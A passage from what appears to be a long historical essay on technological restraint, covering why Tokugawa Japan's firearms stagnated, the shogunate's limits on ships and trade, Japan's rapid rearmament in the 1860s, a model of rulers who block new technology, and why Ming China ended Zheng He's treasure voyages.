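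The fall in time at war from 71% to 29% is a little awkward for the model, since European weapons went on improving through the eighteenth century. But learning depends on how much rulers spend, and time at war is only a rough proxy for that, because a ruler who fights less often but with larger armies and navies can still spend more.

India is the more important test. Its rulers fought one another constantly in the eighteenth century, yet they imported their military innovations. If rivalry were enough, India should have been as inventive as Europe. Hoffman's explanation is that Indian rulers found it too difficult to mobilise resources, according to Daudin (2016), who reviewed his 2015 book on the same subject for the *Economic History Review*. This corresponds to the third row of the table, where war is as likely as in the first but total spending is only a fifth as large. There may also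 be a simpler reason, that a ruler who can buy a better gun from a European has less need to invent one. Both explanations could be true, and the model cannot separate them because it has no market in which rulers can buy weapons from outsiders.

In Hoffman's full account, as Daudin summarises it, rapid improvement requires frequent wars, heavy military spending, the use of gunpowder, and few obstacles to new ideas spreading between countries. Within Eurasia, only Europe met all four conditions continuously. Tokugawa Japan had neither frequent wars nor heavy military spending, and the shogunate also obstructed the spread of ideas, for instance by forbidding Kunitomo's gunsmiths to teach outsiders.

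Improving weapons also seems to have required actual fighting only for a time. Diplomacy kept Europe relatively peaceful from 1815 to 1914, but its weapons improved enormously. Hoffman attributes this to research and development, which let rivals improve their weapons without fighting. Peace alone therefore does not explain why Japanese guns stopped improving. Europeans spent their years of peace preparing for the next war with a neighbour, but Japanese lords had no such war to prepare for.

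Daudin admires Hoffman's book but considers the formal model "more of a distraction than a support to the argument." He doubts that violent, glory-hungry kings weighed costs and benefits as the equations require. He also notes that in the model the Ottomans and their European enemies fight for the same prize, while elsewhere Hoffman argues that the prize was worth whatever a ruler thought it was worth, and that European kings valued glory unusually highly.

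The model has a serious weakness as an explanation of any particular case, because nobody can observe P, the value of the prize, directly. If two rulers fight, one can say that the prize was large, and if they don't, that it was small. The problem is less severe for Japan, because historians know what penalties a rebel lord faced, whatever he thought the prize was worth.

*Firearms*, De Re Militari's review of a book by the historian Kenneth Chase, sets out his argument that the history of guns depended on the type of enemy each state faced. Early guns were almost useless on horseback, so states whose main enemies were mounted nomads had little reason to develop them. Europeans faced infantry, against whom guns worked well. According to Chase, Japan had effective infantry from about 1300, as Europe did. This helps explain why the Japanese took up guns so eagerly, but not why they stopped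 improving them, since the lords' likely enemies in 1700 were the same kind of soldiers as in 1575.

The reviewer's objection to Chase is closer to Hoffman's view. The reviewer argues that Chase assumes states always have the same incentive to develop weapons, whereas they usually develop them when their survival is at stake, and that Japan arguably faced less competitive pressure than anywhere else. The claim about Japan is plausible for the Tokugawa period but plainly wrong for the century before, when lords who fell behind lost their domains.

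### Morillo's case for government

Hoffman starts from war, while Morillo starts from government and uses Japan to test a claim about Europe. The historian Geoffrey Parker had argued that gunpowder caused Europe's "military revolution". In his account, infantry with muskets could destroy cavalry, and cannon could destroy medieval castles. Engineers in Italy then designed low, angular forts that could withstand cannon, which led to longer sieges and larger armies. Governments had to become more efficient to pay for these armies, and modern states developed as a result.

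Parker's claim that guns led to larger armies and stronger governments is hard to test in Europe, because guns and governments developed together there over several centuries. In Japan, the first matchlocks are known to have arrived in 1543. If Parker was right, larger armies and stronger governments should have appeared there well after that date, because guns had little effect on warfare for decades. If strong government came first, Japan should already have been changing before 1543.

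Morillo finds that Japanese lords were building stronger governments and larger infantry forces before guns arrived. After the Ōnin War ended in 1477, no central government had real power, and lords built small, compact domains that they could control. By 1491, Hōjō Sōun was keeping conquered land under his own administration and using its income to pay his army. Lords wrote law codes, surveyed land, encouraged trade around their castles and recruited villagers as foot soldiers. Another lord, Asakura Toshikage, understood the economics of mass infantry sixty years before anyone in Japan owned a matchlock. He died in 1481, leaving advice that a sword worth 10,000 cash would not defeat a hundred men with spears worth 100 cash each.

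When matchlocks arrived, lords bought them for soldiers who were used to obeying orders in formation. Some bowmen became gunners. Guns made little difference on the battlefield until the early 1560s, and cannon had little effect on castles until even later. Azuchi Castle, begun in 1576, was the first in Japan built to withstand gunpowder weapons.

His figures for army size are less conclusive than his argument requires. He writes that the forces of individual domains had reached a few tens of thousands by the 1540s and 1550s, but the examples in his notes are an army of 10,000 in 1559, others of 10,000 to 15,000 from about the same time, and one that grew from 7,000 in the 1560s to 36,000 in 1585. All of these date from after 1543, when the first guns arrived, so they don't show that armies were already large before then. They still give him some support, because guns were rare in 1559. His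 evidence about administration is stronger, since much of it dates from the fifteenth century.

Morillo writes that under the Tokugawa, after 1600, gunpowder technology "developed no independent momentum." The domains survived as separate governments but no longer competed militarily. The rulers had used guns, new tactics and better administration to win power, and now wanted to keep things as they were. They restored rigid social classes and revived Confucian teaching to support them. Morillo considers this a remarkable achievement, and evidence of how far politics can control technology.

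According to Enomoto, most English-language writers on the subject draw heavily on Perrin. Morillo also took some of his facts from Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun*, though he criticises Perrin for not analysing the politics. However, Morillo's explanation does not require guns to have disappeared, so it is consistent with the evidence that they remained common in the villages.

Morillo and Hoffman disagree less than they appear to. Efficient government is one of the things that keeps c low in Hoffman's model, and Morillo argues that military competition was crucial even though guns were not. Eighteenth-century Indian rulers had plenty of rivals but could not raise enough money, and they invented little. The Tokugawa also invented little, although they had the most effective government Japan had ever had, but they had no rivals to fight. Europe had both rivals and revenue. If strong government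 were enough to produce better guns, Japan's should have improved faster after 1600 than before, but they did not.

### The pride of the samurai

Perrin claimed that the samurai, an extremely large class according to Watt, hated guns. If so, Japanese guns stopped improving because the people who would have used them disliked them.

Samurai resentment of guns does not by itself explain the timing, because samurai had just as much reason to resent guns in 1575 as in 1675, yet the lords of 1575 armed their men with them. Morillo describes how those lords forced warriors to fight in formation and made it a capital offence to leave the ranks for hand-to-hand combat, which had once been the best way to win fame. A lord who let his samurai fight in the old style would probably have lost to one who did not. Samurai pride did not suddenly grow stronger after 1600, but with the country unified, lords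 could indulge it at no risk.

The samurai had schools of marksmanship, which also counts against the idea that they despised the gun, but status may explain why they kept using the same kind of gun. A samurai gained prestige in these schools by mastering an inherited technique, so he had no use for a new mechanism that made it obsolete. This is an inference from how the schools worked, and nobody has shown that concern for status prevented any particular improvement. The samurai would also have found it very hard to keep to the old gun if a neighbouring lord had been re-arming.

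### Restraint or lack of interest

Many historians think there is nothing to explain, because Japan was at peace. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021), a blog post about Perrin's critics, quotes two of them. Conrad Totman, a historian of Japan, wrote in a review of Perrin that "guns went out of style because war ended." He thought that with samurai no longer fighting one another and the public defenceless, guns were an unnecessarily expensive and clumsy way to deter trouble. Peter Lorge, a military historian, wrote that Japan's gunpowder revolution was not so much reversed as "rendered irrelevant by peace."

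The blogger, writing from what he called the peaceful, gun-thick American South, replied that it is far from obvious that people at peace will find their guns irrelevant. He is right that peace alone doesn't end the demand for guns, and the Tokugawa villages are a better example than his own, because farmers there wanted guns through two centuries without a war. Totman was wrong to suppose that the public was defenceless. But the farmers had little reason to want better guns, since a matchlock loaded with powder and no ball was good enough to frighten a boar. The buyers who would have paid for faster loading or a more reliable lock were rulers preparing for battle, and their demand vanished.

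If so, the standstill mostly fails the test for restraint. Better guns were available, at least from Dutch traders, but hardly anyone with power wanted them. Morillo doesn't name an occasion when a shogun considered a better gun and turned it down. He shows that rulers wanted stability and that weapons stopped changing, which could reflect a deliberate policy or could mean that nobody thought about the matter.

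Part of this was still arguably restraint. The shogunate repeatedly chose to keep the lords from fighting, which removed the demand for better weapons. But it was restraining other people, and it gave up very little by going without better guns itself.

This makes Tokugawa Japan a poor test of the insulation claim, although people cite it more often than any other case to support that claim. The lack of rivals made it safe for the shogunate to do without better guns, but it also removed the main reason to want them. Because the shogunate had no temptation to resist, we can learn little from its behaviour about whether an actor with dangerous rivals could hold back, or whether one without them would give up something it really wanted.

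Morillo gives another reason for caution about applying the case to the present. He argues that stable pre-industrial societies were built to resist change and usually kept technology subordinate to politics, so the rapid spread of a revolutionary technology was a sign that the political order had already broken down. He exempts the modern world, which he thinks depends on constant technological change to keep its order stable. The standstill was easy for the Tokugawa because hardly anyone's income or power depended on guns getting better, and a modern government that wanted to imitate them would not have that advantage.

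## What foreign warships changed in Japan

Many people in Tokugawa Japan wanted ocean-going ships and foreign trade, while few wanted better guns. Lords in western Japan had grown rich on commerce with the Asian mainland and wanted more of it. The shogunate restricted both ships and trade for more than two hundred years, which was closer to technological restraint than anything it did about firearms. These restrictions are also a fairer test of the insulation claim, because foreign warships ended them.

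### Limits on ships and trade

In 1609 Tokugawa Ieyasu took away the large warships of the western lords. In 1635 his grandson Iemitsu forbade lords to build ships that could carry 500 koku of rice (about 90 cubic metres) or more. Three years later he exempted merchant ships, which suggests that he was worried about private navies rather than freight. Iemitsu himself had a giant warship, the *Atakemaru*, which his successors broke up in 1682 and did not replace, leaving the shogunate without large warships too.

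The shogunate narrowed foreign contact in stages. English traders left in 1623 because their business lost money, and the shogunate expelled the Spanish a year later. Between 1633 and 1639 it forbade Japanese to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese. In 1641 it moved the Dutch to Dejima, an artificial islet in Nagasaki harbour. Chinese merchants could also trade at Nagasaki, and Koreans, Ryukyuans and the Ainu of the far north traded through particular domains. Satsuma, a domain in the far south-west that the shogunate distrusted, handled the Ryukyu trade and so kept its own foreign income.

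These rules could keep Japanese in and unarmed foreign merchants out, but against a European navy Japan still relied on distance.

### Forty-five years of warnings

In October 1808 the British frigate *Phaeton* entered Nagasaki under a Dutch flag, looking for Dutch ships to capture. Its captain seized two men from the Dutch trading post and demanded supplies, threatening to burn the ships in the harbour. The Saga domain, whose turn it was to guard the port, had sent most of its men home. The magistrate of Nagasaki handed over the supplies and then killed himself.

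The shogunate responded in 1825 by ordering coastal officials to fire on any Western ship that came near the shore. In 1837 they fired on the *Morrison*, an American merchant ship that was trying to bring home seven shipwrecked Japanese. After learning in 1842 that China was losing the Opium War to Britain, the shogunate withdrew the order and told officials to give foreign ships fuel, water and food and send them away. The limits on large ships and on trade stayed in force.

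In the early 1840s the shogunate had a chance to copy Western armies. *Guns for the Samurai* (Romanchev, 2024), a study of Western small arms in Japan, describes how Takashima Shūhan, a rich Nagasaki official, bought muskets and cannon through the Dutch and trained about 300 men to use them. In 1841 his men demonstrated their skills to the shogunate's officials on a field near Edo. The officials were impressed, bought his guns and considered putting him in charge of a gunnery school. The following year the shogunate arrested him for acting without authority, and it did not pardon him until 1853.

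Samurai gunners also had a practical reason to keep the matchlock. According to Romanchev, they thought the flintlock was less accurate, because the blow of the flint disturbed the shooter's aim, and it often misfired. Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, contrasts Western infantry, who fired in massed volleys, with Japanese gunners, who trained as individual marksmen. A misaimed shot matters less in a volley than in a marksmanship school. So Japanese guns may have changed little partly because the matchlock suited the way samurai shot.

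### What followed Perry's visit

In July 1853 Commodore Perry anchored four American warships off Uraga, near Edo. The Dutch had warned the shogunate a year earlier that he was coming, but it had no ship that could stop him. The senior councillor, Abe Masahiro, took the unusual step of asking the lords for advice. About three months after Perry arrived, the shogunate lifted its ban on large ships, which had lasted more than two centuries. *幕末期芸州浅野家の軍備増強*, Sakamoto's study of how one domain acquired steamships, dates the change to the ninth month of that year. Perry came back in 1854 with a larger squadron, and the shogunate signed a treaty that opened two ports.

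Rearmament began at once. The shogunate made Takashima an instructor, and in 1855 Dutch officers opened a naval school in Nagasaki with twenty teachers. That year an American ship also brought 10,000 flintlock muskets, at five dollars each. They were old stock that Western armies were getting rid of, and Japan was a good market for them.

When the shogunate sent a mission to the United States in 1860, ordinary Japanese still faced the death penalty for going abroad. According to Unseen Japan's *How the Samurai Saw the U.S. Civil War*, 77 of the 96 Japanese on the mission were samurai. In December 1860, some of the shogunate's samurai asked a Prussian sergeant in Edo to show them his breech-loading rifle, which loads from the rear instead of down the barrel. He did, but he would not lend it to them overnight.

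### Satsuma and Chōshū

Foreign powers put pressure on Japan as a whole while its strongest domains put pressure on the shogunate, and each pressure made the other harder to resist.

Satsuma samurai killed an English merchant in 1862, and in August 1863 seven British warships came to Kagoshima, the domain's capital, to demand compensation. The fighting burned down much of the town, though Satsuma's batteries killed the captain of the British flagship. Satsuma paid and then began buying weapons from Britain. Chōshū, at the western end of the main island, had started firing on foreign ships in the Shimonoseki strait in June 1863. In September 1864 a fleet of British, French, Dutch and American ships destroyed Chōshū's batteries and carried off the guns. Having seen what Western arms could do, both domains stopped trying to expel foreigners by force.

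The shogunate could not let the domains arm against foreigners without also letting them arm against itself. Romanchev traces its changes of policy. Under a commercial treaty of 1858, it controlled the whole arms trade. In 1859 one of its senior councillors allowed weapons sales in the open ports. In the summer of 1863, when radicals in the domains were demanding war on the foreigners, the shogunate tried to take back control, but it was too late because merchants were supplying whoever could pay. In 1865 Satsuma bought rifles at Nagasaki in its own name and passed them to Chōshū, the shogunate's open enemy. In *The Global Weapons Trade and the Meiji Restoration*, Fuess (2020) argues that this trade went far beyond a few adventurers such as the Scottish merchant Thomas Glover, and that the same firms often sold to several sides.

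In 1866 the shogunate sent an army against Chōshū and lost. A samurai from Kaga who watched the fighting at Ogura that September described the Chōshū troops in his diary, which Hoya quotes. They ran forward together, halted at a drumbeat, scattered and hid, and showed their faces only to fire or crawl. They had new guns that loaded from the back, and no spears. Since 1862 the shogunate had been replacing its own units of guns, bows and spears with riflemen. Conscripts eventually made up half its forces, and many of the samurai units broke up.

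In late 1867 the last shogun, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, formally returned power to the emperor. War broke out outside Kyoto in January 1868, with Satsuma and Chōshū leading the emperor's side. The new government called up only riflemen and gunners from the domains, though men still cut off enemy heads as trophies. Some of the shogunate's supporters held out at Hakodate in the north until 1869. *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* (2024), a chapter in the *New Cambridge History of Japan*, argues that military reform and new weapons helped cause the shogunate's fall and were not just a consequence of it.

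### How quickly Japan rearmed

Romanchev gives the number of small arms imported through each port. The figures below are rounded to the nearest hundred, and the last column includes Yokohama's imports for 1865 and 1866, which his yearly totals leave out.

| Year | Yokohama | Nagasaki | Kobe and Osaka | All ports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | 5,800 | no figure | none | 5,800 |
| 1864 | 11,600 | no figure | none | 11,600 |
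| 1865 | 56,800 | 25,900 | none | 82,700 |
| 1866 | about 53,000 | 21,600 | none | about 74,600 |
| 1867 | 102,300 | 65,400 | none | 167,700 |
| 1868 | 106,000 | 36,500 | 14,300 | 156,800 |
| 1869 | 58,600 | 19,200 | 30,000 | 107,800 |

Japan's gun imports over the seven years add up to about 607,000. Hoya's own estimate, which Romanchev also cites, is 516,844. Yokohama's figure for 1866 is uncertain because a fire destroyed some of the records there. The surviving records list 35,427 guns from May to December, and historians scale that up to a full year. Even the lower estimate is more than two and a half times the 200,000 matchlocks that Romanchev thinks Japan had in 1840.

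Buyers in Japan could get modern rifles partly because the American Civil War ended in 1865. Some 900,000 British Enfield rifles had gone to the United States during the war, and dealers then shipped many of them to Hong Kong and Shanghai. The Enfield fired the Minié bullet of 1848, which was small enough to slide down the barrel and then expanded to grip the rifling. In test results that Hoya reproduces, twenty men fired ten shots each at a target six feet high and twenty feet wide. The smoothbore musket's hit rate fell from 74.5% at 100 yards to 4.5% at 400 yards, while the Minié rifle's fell from 94.5% to 52.5%.

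Satsuma held a contest of its own in February 1865, with the domain's lord watching. Its matchlock masters fired repeatedly at a metal target, about three feet square, from 200 yards. They mostly missed, and their few hits left only white marks. An eleven-year-old boy then fired an American breech-loader, and every bullet went halfway through the metal. Satsuma bought about 6,600 guns through Nagasaki in roughly the two years to November 1868. A short Enfield cost it between 12½ and a little over 14 ryō, the gold coin of the time, and a Snider breech-loader more than 26.

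Japanese workshops made many of the early Western-style guns. In 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 muskets on a Dutch pattern at its armoury in Edo, and by 1861 it had 8,000, made under contract by gunnery teachers. Hoya thinks that most muskets of this type in Japan were Japanese-made. Smiths in Sakai and elsewhere produced them, and others fitted new locks to old matchlocks. In 1861 the shogunate also planned to copy 2,000 American rifles, but according to Romanchev it soon gave up trying to make its own arms.

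Breech-loaders were harder to make. Hoya says Japan could not produce them and had to import them, and that they also left armies dependent on foreign ammunition. The Pitt Rivers Museum in Oxford has a breech-loading carbine that a gunsmith in the Tosa domain made in 1865, so a skilled smith could evidently make one by hand. Traditional gunsmithing could match the weapons of the 1840s, but nobody in Japan had the machinery to produce breech-loaders by the thousand, so the country had to import newer guns.

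### A model of rulers who block change

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) offers a general explanation for why the shogunate waited so long. A ruler may reject a technology that would make his country richer and raise his own tax income because it can also enrich his competitors, or cause unrest in places where he has not stationed troops. Acemoglu and Robinson call this danger to the ruler the political replacement effect. In the early nineteenth century, for example, the Austrian emperor Francis I refused a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country."

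In their model, a new technology multiplies a country's output by α > 1. The ruler takes a fixed share of output as tax and decides whether to adopt the technology. The citizens then learn the cost of replacing him, which is partly random, and replace him if that would leave them better off. His successor always adopts the technology. If the ruler has already adopted it, a successor would not raise output, so the citizens replace him only if the cost is negative, meaning that they would be better off without him anyway. If he has refused, they replace him whenever the cost is less than α − 1, the proportional gain in output they are missing.

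Two numbers describe the ruler's position. The first, μ, measures how hard he is to replace if he adopts. The second, γ, is at least 1, and measures how much safer he is if he refuses. His chance of staying in power is then

½ + μ if he adopts, and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he refuses,

where anything above 1 counts as certainty and anything below 0 as no chance. Adopting also multiplies his future income by α, so he refuses when

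½ + γμ − (α − 1) > α(½ + μ).

As long as both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, this is the same as γ > α + 3(α − 1)/(2μ). A ruler is more likely to refuse a technology that brings a small gain and would badly weaken his hold on power.

A foreign threat adds a second danger. T is the strength of a possible invader. The ruler escapes invasion with probability 1/T if he has refused and α/T if he has adopted, again capped at 1. Each side of the comparison is then multiplied by the matching probability. The table uses α = 1.2 and γ = 3.

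| Ruler | μ | T | Value of adopting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak hold on power | 0 | no threat | 0.60 | 0.30 | adopts |
| Moderate hold | 0.2 | no threat | 0.84 | 0.90 | refuses |
| Very strong hold | 0.5 | no threat | 1.20 | 1.00 | adopts |
| Moderate hold, foreign threat | 0.2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | adopts |

A weak ruler adopts the new technology because his subjects would otherwise replace him, and a very strong ruler adopts it because nothing can dislodge him. A ruler of intermediate strength refuses, though a foreign threat may change his mind. The threat can raise the relative value of adopting by a factor of α at most, so a ruler with μ = 0.1 and γ = 6 would still refuse however strong the invader was. In an extension of the model, rulers also refuse more readily when they draw large incomes from land or office that do not depend on the new technology.

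### Does the shogunate fit?

Acemoglu and Robinson apply the model to Japan. They read Tokugawa policy as "a calculated conservatism to maximize the longevity of the regime", which ended when China's defeat and Perry's squadron made the foreign danger plain. They admit that their historical interpretations are speculative. The limit on ships fits their reading well, since Iemitsu restricted the lords' fleets but let merchant ships grow. Takashima's arrest fits too, since a nervous ruler would worry about an official in distant Nagasaki who had trained 300 men in Western gunnery, however useful his guns were.

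The shogunate faced no serious rival for two centuries, and the model predicts that a ruler with such a strong hold on power will adopt, so the shogunate's refusal seems to count against the model. But the long peace shows only how secure the shogunate was while it refused, which is γμ in the model. Its security after opening up is μ, which nobody could observe before 1853. The shogunate fell within fifteen years of that date, which suggests that μ was fairly low. However, this infers μ from the outcome, and the model is hard to refute if we can choose its numbers afterwards.

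The timing is a more serious difficulty. The *Phaeton* exposed Nagasaki's weakness in 1808, and the shogunate responded with more exclusion. By 1842 it knew of China's defeat in the Opium War, and it responded with a small concession and Takashima's arrest. If the foreign threat changed policy, it did so only after coming within sight of Edo. Perhaps officials underestimated the threat, or perhaps they understood it and feared the lords more. The model can represent the second possibility, but not a ruler who is slow to believe bad news.

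The model also has one ruler who decides for the whole country, but Japan had a shogun and more than two hundred lords, and after 1859 a lord with money could adopt new weapons on his own. By 1865 the shogunate was buying the best rifles on the market mainly because Chōshū already had them. That is closer to the first row of the table, where a weak ruler must modernise to survive, than to the last. The model also has a foreign invader remove the ruler, but the shogun's own lords removed him, using foreign guns.

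### Guns, ships, money and divided rule

The gun laws probably did the least harm. Lauro attributes the decline in Japanese gun technology to the lack of war, the weapons rules and limited foreign contact. Because all three lasted for the same two centuries, nobody can measure their separate effects. But the gap in small arms was modest in 1853. Many European soldiers still carried smoothbore muskets, the Minié bullet was five years old, and most leading armies adopted breech-loaders only in the late 1860s. Even if Japan had kept up with Europe until 1850, it would have had to replace nearly all its guns in the following twenty years.

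The limits on ships mattered more than the limits on firearms, because muskets were no use against a squadron in Edo Bay. But China had plenty of ships and still lost to the British. Japan most lacked steam engines and the industry to build them. The shogunate's limits on foreign contact help explain why, though Japan's Asian neighbours also lacked steam engines and that industry.

Money constrained everyone. Sakamoto notes that lifting the ban pushed the domains from defending the coast with small boats into building navies, which were far more expensive. The keenest buyers of Western ships were the shogunate, Satsuma, Chōshū, Hizen and Tosa. Most of these domains were also prominent in the overthrow of the shogunate or in the government that replaced it. The shogunate was also held responsible for its subjects' quarrels, and after the attack on Shimonoseki it agreed to pay an indemnity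 of three million dollars for what Chōshū had done.

Divided rule probably sped up Japan's rearmament and certainly made it harder for the shogunate to survive. Domains competed to buy rifles, as they had competed for guns in the sixteenth century, and no official in Edo could veto a purchase made in Nagasaki. The new government saw the danger of divided rule, so it abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873.

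### Did restraint fail?

On one reading, Japan's restraint collapsed as soon as rivals could exploit it. The shogunate dropped its ban on large ships within months of Perry's visit and lost power within fifteen years. Foreign governments imposed treaties that exempted their citizens from Japanese courts, and Japan did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911. This is close to what one would expect if the strong form of the insulation claim were true.

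The restraint lasted more than two hundred years, and its consequences were bearable. Japan rearmed in less than a generation and, unlike many of its neighbours, never became a colony. Rearmament was probably only part of the reason it stayed independent. The great majority of the imported rifles arrived after September 1864, when the foreign bombardments were over, and Japanese soldiers mostly used them against one another. Western governments wanted trade more than territory in Japan, and the United States was fighting its civil war from 1861 to 1865. If Japan had faced a more determined enemy in 1853, it might not have had fifteen years to catch up.

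Japan also needed someone to buy guns from. The countries whose ships threatened it were selling it their surplus guns, and it could copy their drill and hire their officers. Without willing sellers, two centuries of restricting firearms would have done Japan much more harm.

Diamond argued that societies that give up guns are either conquered by neighbours who kept them or change their minds. Something of both happened in Japan in the 1860s. The country bought the weapons it had gone without, while the shogunate, which had held back from adopting them, lost to domestic rivals who rearmed more effectively. A shogun in 1853 who cared only about keeping his family in power would have been right to fear Western weapons, but he could not have kept them out.

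## Why Ming China ended its treasure voyages

Japan's limits on large ships mostly stopped lords from building navies they did not yet have, whereas the Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644, gave up an existing fleet that no other state could match. Between 1405 and 1433 Zheng He, a eunuch of the imperial court, led seven expeditions, some of which reached Arabia and East Africa. The popular story is right that the government then chose to end the voyages. It is mostly wrong in claiming that China also turned its back on the sea, burned the records and so left itself helpless when Europeans arrived with better ships and guns.

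### Fleets with an army aboard

The Yongle emperor seized the throne from his nephew in 1402 and spent the next twenty-two years pressing neighbouring rulers to acknowledge him. Wade's *The Zheng He Voyages* (2004) treats the fleets as part of a general push to the south. Ming armies took over small states in Yunnan, invaded Vietnam in 1406 and made it a province, while the fleets sailed to the Western Ocean, the Chinese name for South-East Asia west of Borneo and the Indian Ocean. Wade thinks the emperor wanted to make his rule look legitimate, display Ming power and collect treasure. According to Columbia University's *The Ming Voyages*, he saw the Mongols as the main danger and led many of the northern campaigns himself. He put Zheng He, whom he had known since his youth, in charge of the voyages.

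Joseph Needham, the British historian of Chinese science, contrasted these expeditions, which he saw as peaceful, with the Portuguese ones that followed. Robert Finlay criticised this view in a 2000 article, which The Wilson Quarterly's *The Ming Voyages* summarises, and Wade's list of incidents is hard to reconcile with it. In 1407 Zheng He's men fought a Chinese pirate chief at Palembang, on Sumatra, and reported killing 5,000 people. In the same year 170 of them died in a clash on Java. The emperor demanded 60,000 liang of gold in compensation, more than two tonnes, and reminded the Javanese king of what had just happened to Vietnam. In 1411 Zheng He captured a royal city in Sri Lanka and took the king back to China.

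Wade describes the voyages as gunboat diplomacy and estimates that perhaps 26,000 of the 28,000 people on some expeditions were military men. That estimate goes a little beyond his evidence, since the crew list he cites counts sailors and clerks together with the troops, but he is surely right that the fleets carried an army. The fleets also had depots at Malacca and near the northern end of the strait, and the port of Malacca grew up under Ming protection. There is less evidence that the voyages paid for themselves. Wade thinks they brought some economic advantage but never had a sustainable economic base.

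In 1403 the emperor told the military command in Fujian, on the south-east coast, to build 137 ocean-going ships and other units to build almost 400 more. He ordered another 1,180 in 1405, and the court annals record orders for at least 2,868 ships by 1419. Zheng He cannot have needed them all, because his largest fleet was about a tenth of that size. Asia Society's *Chinese Trade in the Indian Ocean* puts the first expedition at 317 ships and almost 28,000 men. Other sources put it at 255 ships, including 62 "treasure ships", the big vessels that gave the voyages their name. Since 255 and 62 add up to 317, the higher figure may count the treasure ships twice.

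Writers usually compare these numbers with those of Columbus, who had 3 ships and 90 men in 1492, according to figures published by UCLA. Wade makes a better comparison with the Dutch East India Company, which sent 181 ships to Asia between 1602 and 1620, about ten a year. In the early years, they carried an average of 111 people each. If 27,800 men sailed with Zheng He in 255 ships, his average was 109, so most of his ships were probably not unusually large. It was extraordinary, though, to send 255 of them at once and keep them supplied for two years.

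### The length of the largest ships

The official history of the Ming, which scholars of the next dynasty finished in 1739, says the largest ships measured 44 zhang by 18, or 447 feet by 183. Mirsky's *China at sea*, a review of Edward Dreyer's book on Zheng He, calls them the largest wooden ships ever built, which they were if those dimensions are correct.

Church (2017), in *Zheng He*, first published in 2005, checks the official history's dimensions for the treasure ships against stone inscriptions, first-hand accounts, shipyard treatises and excavated wrecks. She concludes that a length of 200 to 250 feet is more likely, according to Witt (2015), in *Sanbao taijian Xiyang ji tongsu yanyi*, an annotated bibliography of research on a Ming novel by Luo Maodeng. The novel gives the ships the same enormous dimensions as the official history. Its earliest known version dates from 1597, so Church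 relies mainly on sources from before that year. Tang Zhiba, who has written on the fleet's ships and weapons, argues that no work earlier than the novel contains the dimensions. If so, the official history probably took them, directly or indirectly, from fiction.

The dispute partly depends on the date of a 32-character passage in a Ming edition of the account by Ma Huan, who sailed with Zheng He. The passage also gives the ships' dimensions, and if it was written before 1597, the novel cannot be the original source. Defenders of the big ships also have physical evidence. *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans* (2014) uses the widths of the docks at Nanjing and a rudderpost found there in 1957 to argue for lengths of 390 to 408 feet. The post is 11 metres long, but this is weak evidence of the ship's size, because a Chinese rudderpost had to reach from below the waterline to the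 deck however small the blade was.

National pride has also kept the larger figure alive. In 1905, when Western powers were dividing up China, the reformer Liang Qichao repeated the novel's dimensions as fact and compared the treasure ships with the USS *Minnesota*, a newly launched American battleship. *The Myth of Zheng He's Great Treasure Ships* (Wake, 2004) treats the giant ships as a myth. Church's estimate of 220 feet seems the safest. It also makes the end of the voyages less mysterious, since a ship of that length was big for its day but did not require skills that only one generation of shipwrights possessed.

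### How the voyages stopped

The Yongle emperor temporarily halted the voyages in 1421, after a fire destroyed the main halls of his new palace in Beijing. Later that year he jailed his finance minister, Xia Yuanji, for opposing another campaign against the Mongols. Xia also opposed the voyages.

The Yongle emperor died on the way back from a Mongol campaign in 1424. His son, the Hongxi emperor, freed the jailed finance minister Xia Yuanji and cancelled the voyages as soon as he took the throne, but he died within a year. The next emperor, Xuande, ordered Zheng He to sail once more in June 1430, and the fleet came home in 1433. Zheng He died at about that time. Xuande died in 1435 and left the throne to a small boy, and the officials who governed for the boy did not send another fleet.

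In 1424 the court decided to stop the voyages, but a new emperor reversed the decision. After 1433 nobody gave the order to sail, and the court did not replace the ships as they wore out. The Ming were also retreating on land, where rebels had driven them out of Vietnam in 1428.

Zheng He's fleets were also only part of the traffic. Wade lists 25 entries in the annals for eunuch-led missions by sea between 1403 and the 1430s, and five of them mention Zheng He. Wade thinks the Ming kept policing trade in the region until at least the mid-1440s, but that is a lot to infer from one arrest, recorded in the annals for 1445, of three Javanese who had sailed to trade in Siam.

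### The ban on private voyages

The maritime prohibition, or *haijin*, was a separate policy. The first Ming emperor banned private voyages abroad in 1371, more than thirty years before Zheng He first set out. National Geographic's *China's greatest naval explorer sailed his treasure fleets* (2018) reports that Yongle, who sent Zheng He's fleets across the Indian Ocean, kept the ban and tightened it.

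The court wanted foreign goods to arrive as tribute, in return for gifts, either on the emperor's ships or with foreign envoys. The treasure voyages and the ban on private voyages both served this aim. Once the fleets stopped, foreigners who came with tribute were the only legal source of overseas trade, so the ban became much more restrictive even though the law had not changed.

Ming bans on large ships did not end the treasure voyages, though popular histories often cite them as a cause. An order of 1500 made it a capital crime to build a ship with more than two masts, and another of 1525 called for such ships to be destroyed, but the last expedition had returned two generations or more earlier. The orders targeted smugglers, and the government had to keep issuing them because people kept building the ships.

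Only the end of the state voyages meets the standard of restraint used for Japan, because the court gave up something of its own. The ban on private overseas trade was a ruler restricting his subjects, like Toyotomi's sword hunt, and it worked badly. Merchants on the south-east coast had traded overseas for centuries and continued in secret, often with money from leading local families. In 1548 the official Zhu Wan destroyed the smugglers' harbour at Shuangyu, an island off the coast near Ningbo, and he later had captured smugglers executed. The families who had profited from the trade had friends at court, and Zhu lost his post and killed himself.

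Raids on the coast peaked in the 1550s. Officials called the raiders Japanese pirates, but many were Chinese, and one of their leaders, Wang Zhi, was a merchant who had asked the government to legalise trade. In 1567 the court gave way and let merchants sail under licence from a port in Fujian, although not to Japan. Merchants there had therefore been sailing legally for thirty years by the time of the novel in 1597. Witt writes that the ban had by then made even approaching the coast illegal and had reduced knowledge of the sea to theory, which may be true of the novelist but not of these merchants.

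### Did an official burn the records?

Liu Daxia worked in the Ministry of War in the 1470s. The story is that a court eunuch interested the emperor in the old voyages, the emperor sent for the records, and Liu destroyed them so that nobody could repeat the waste.

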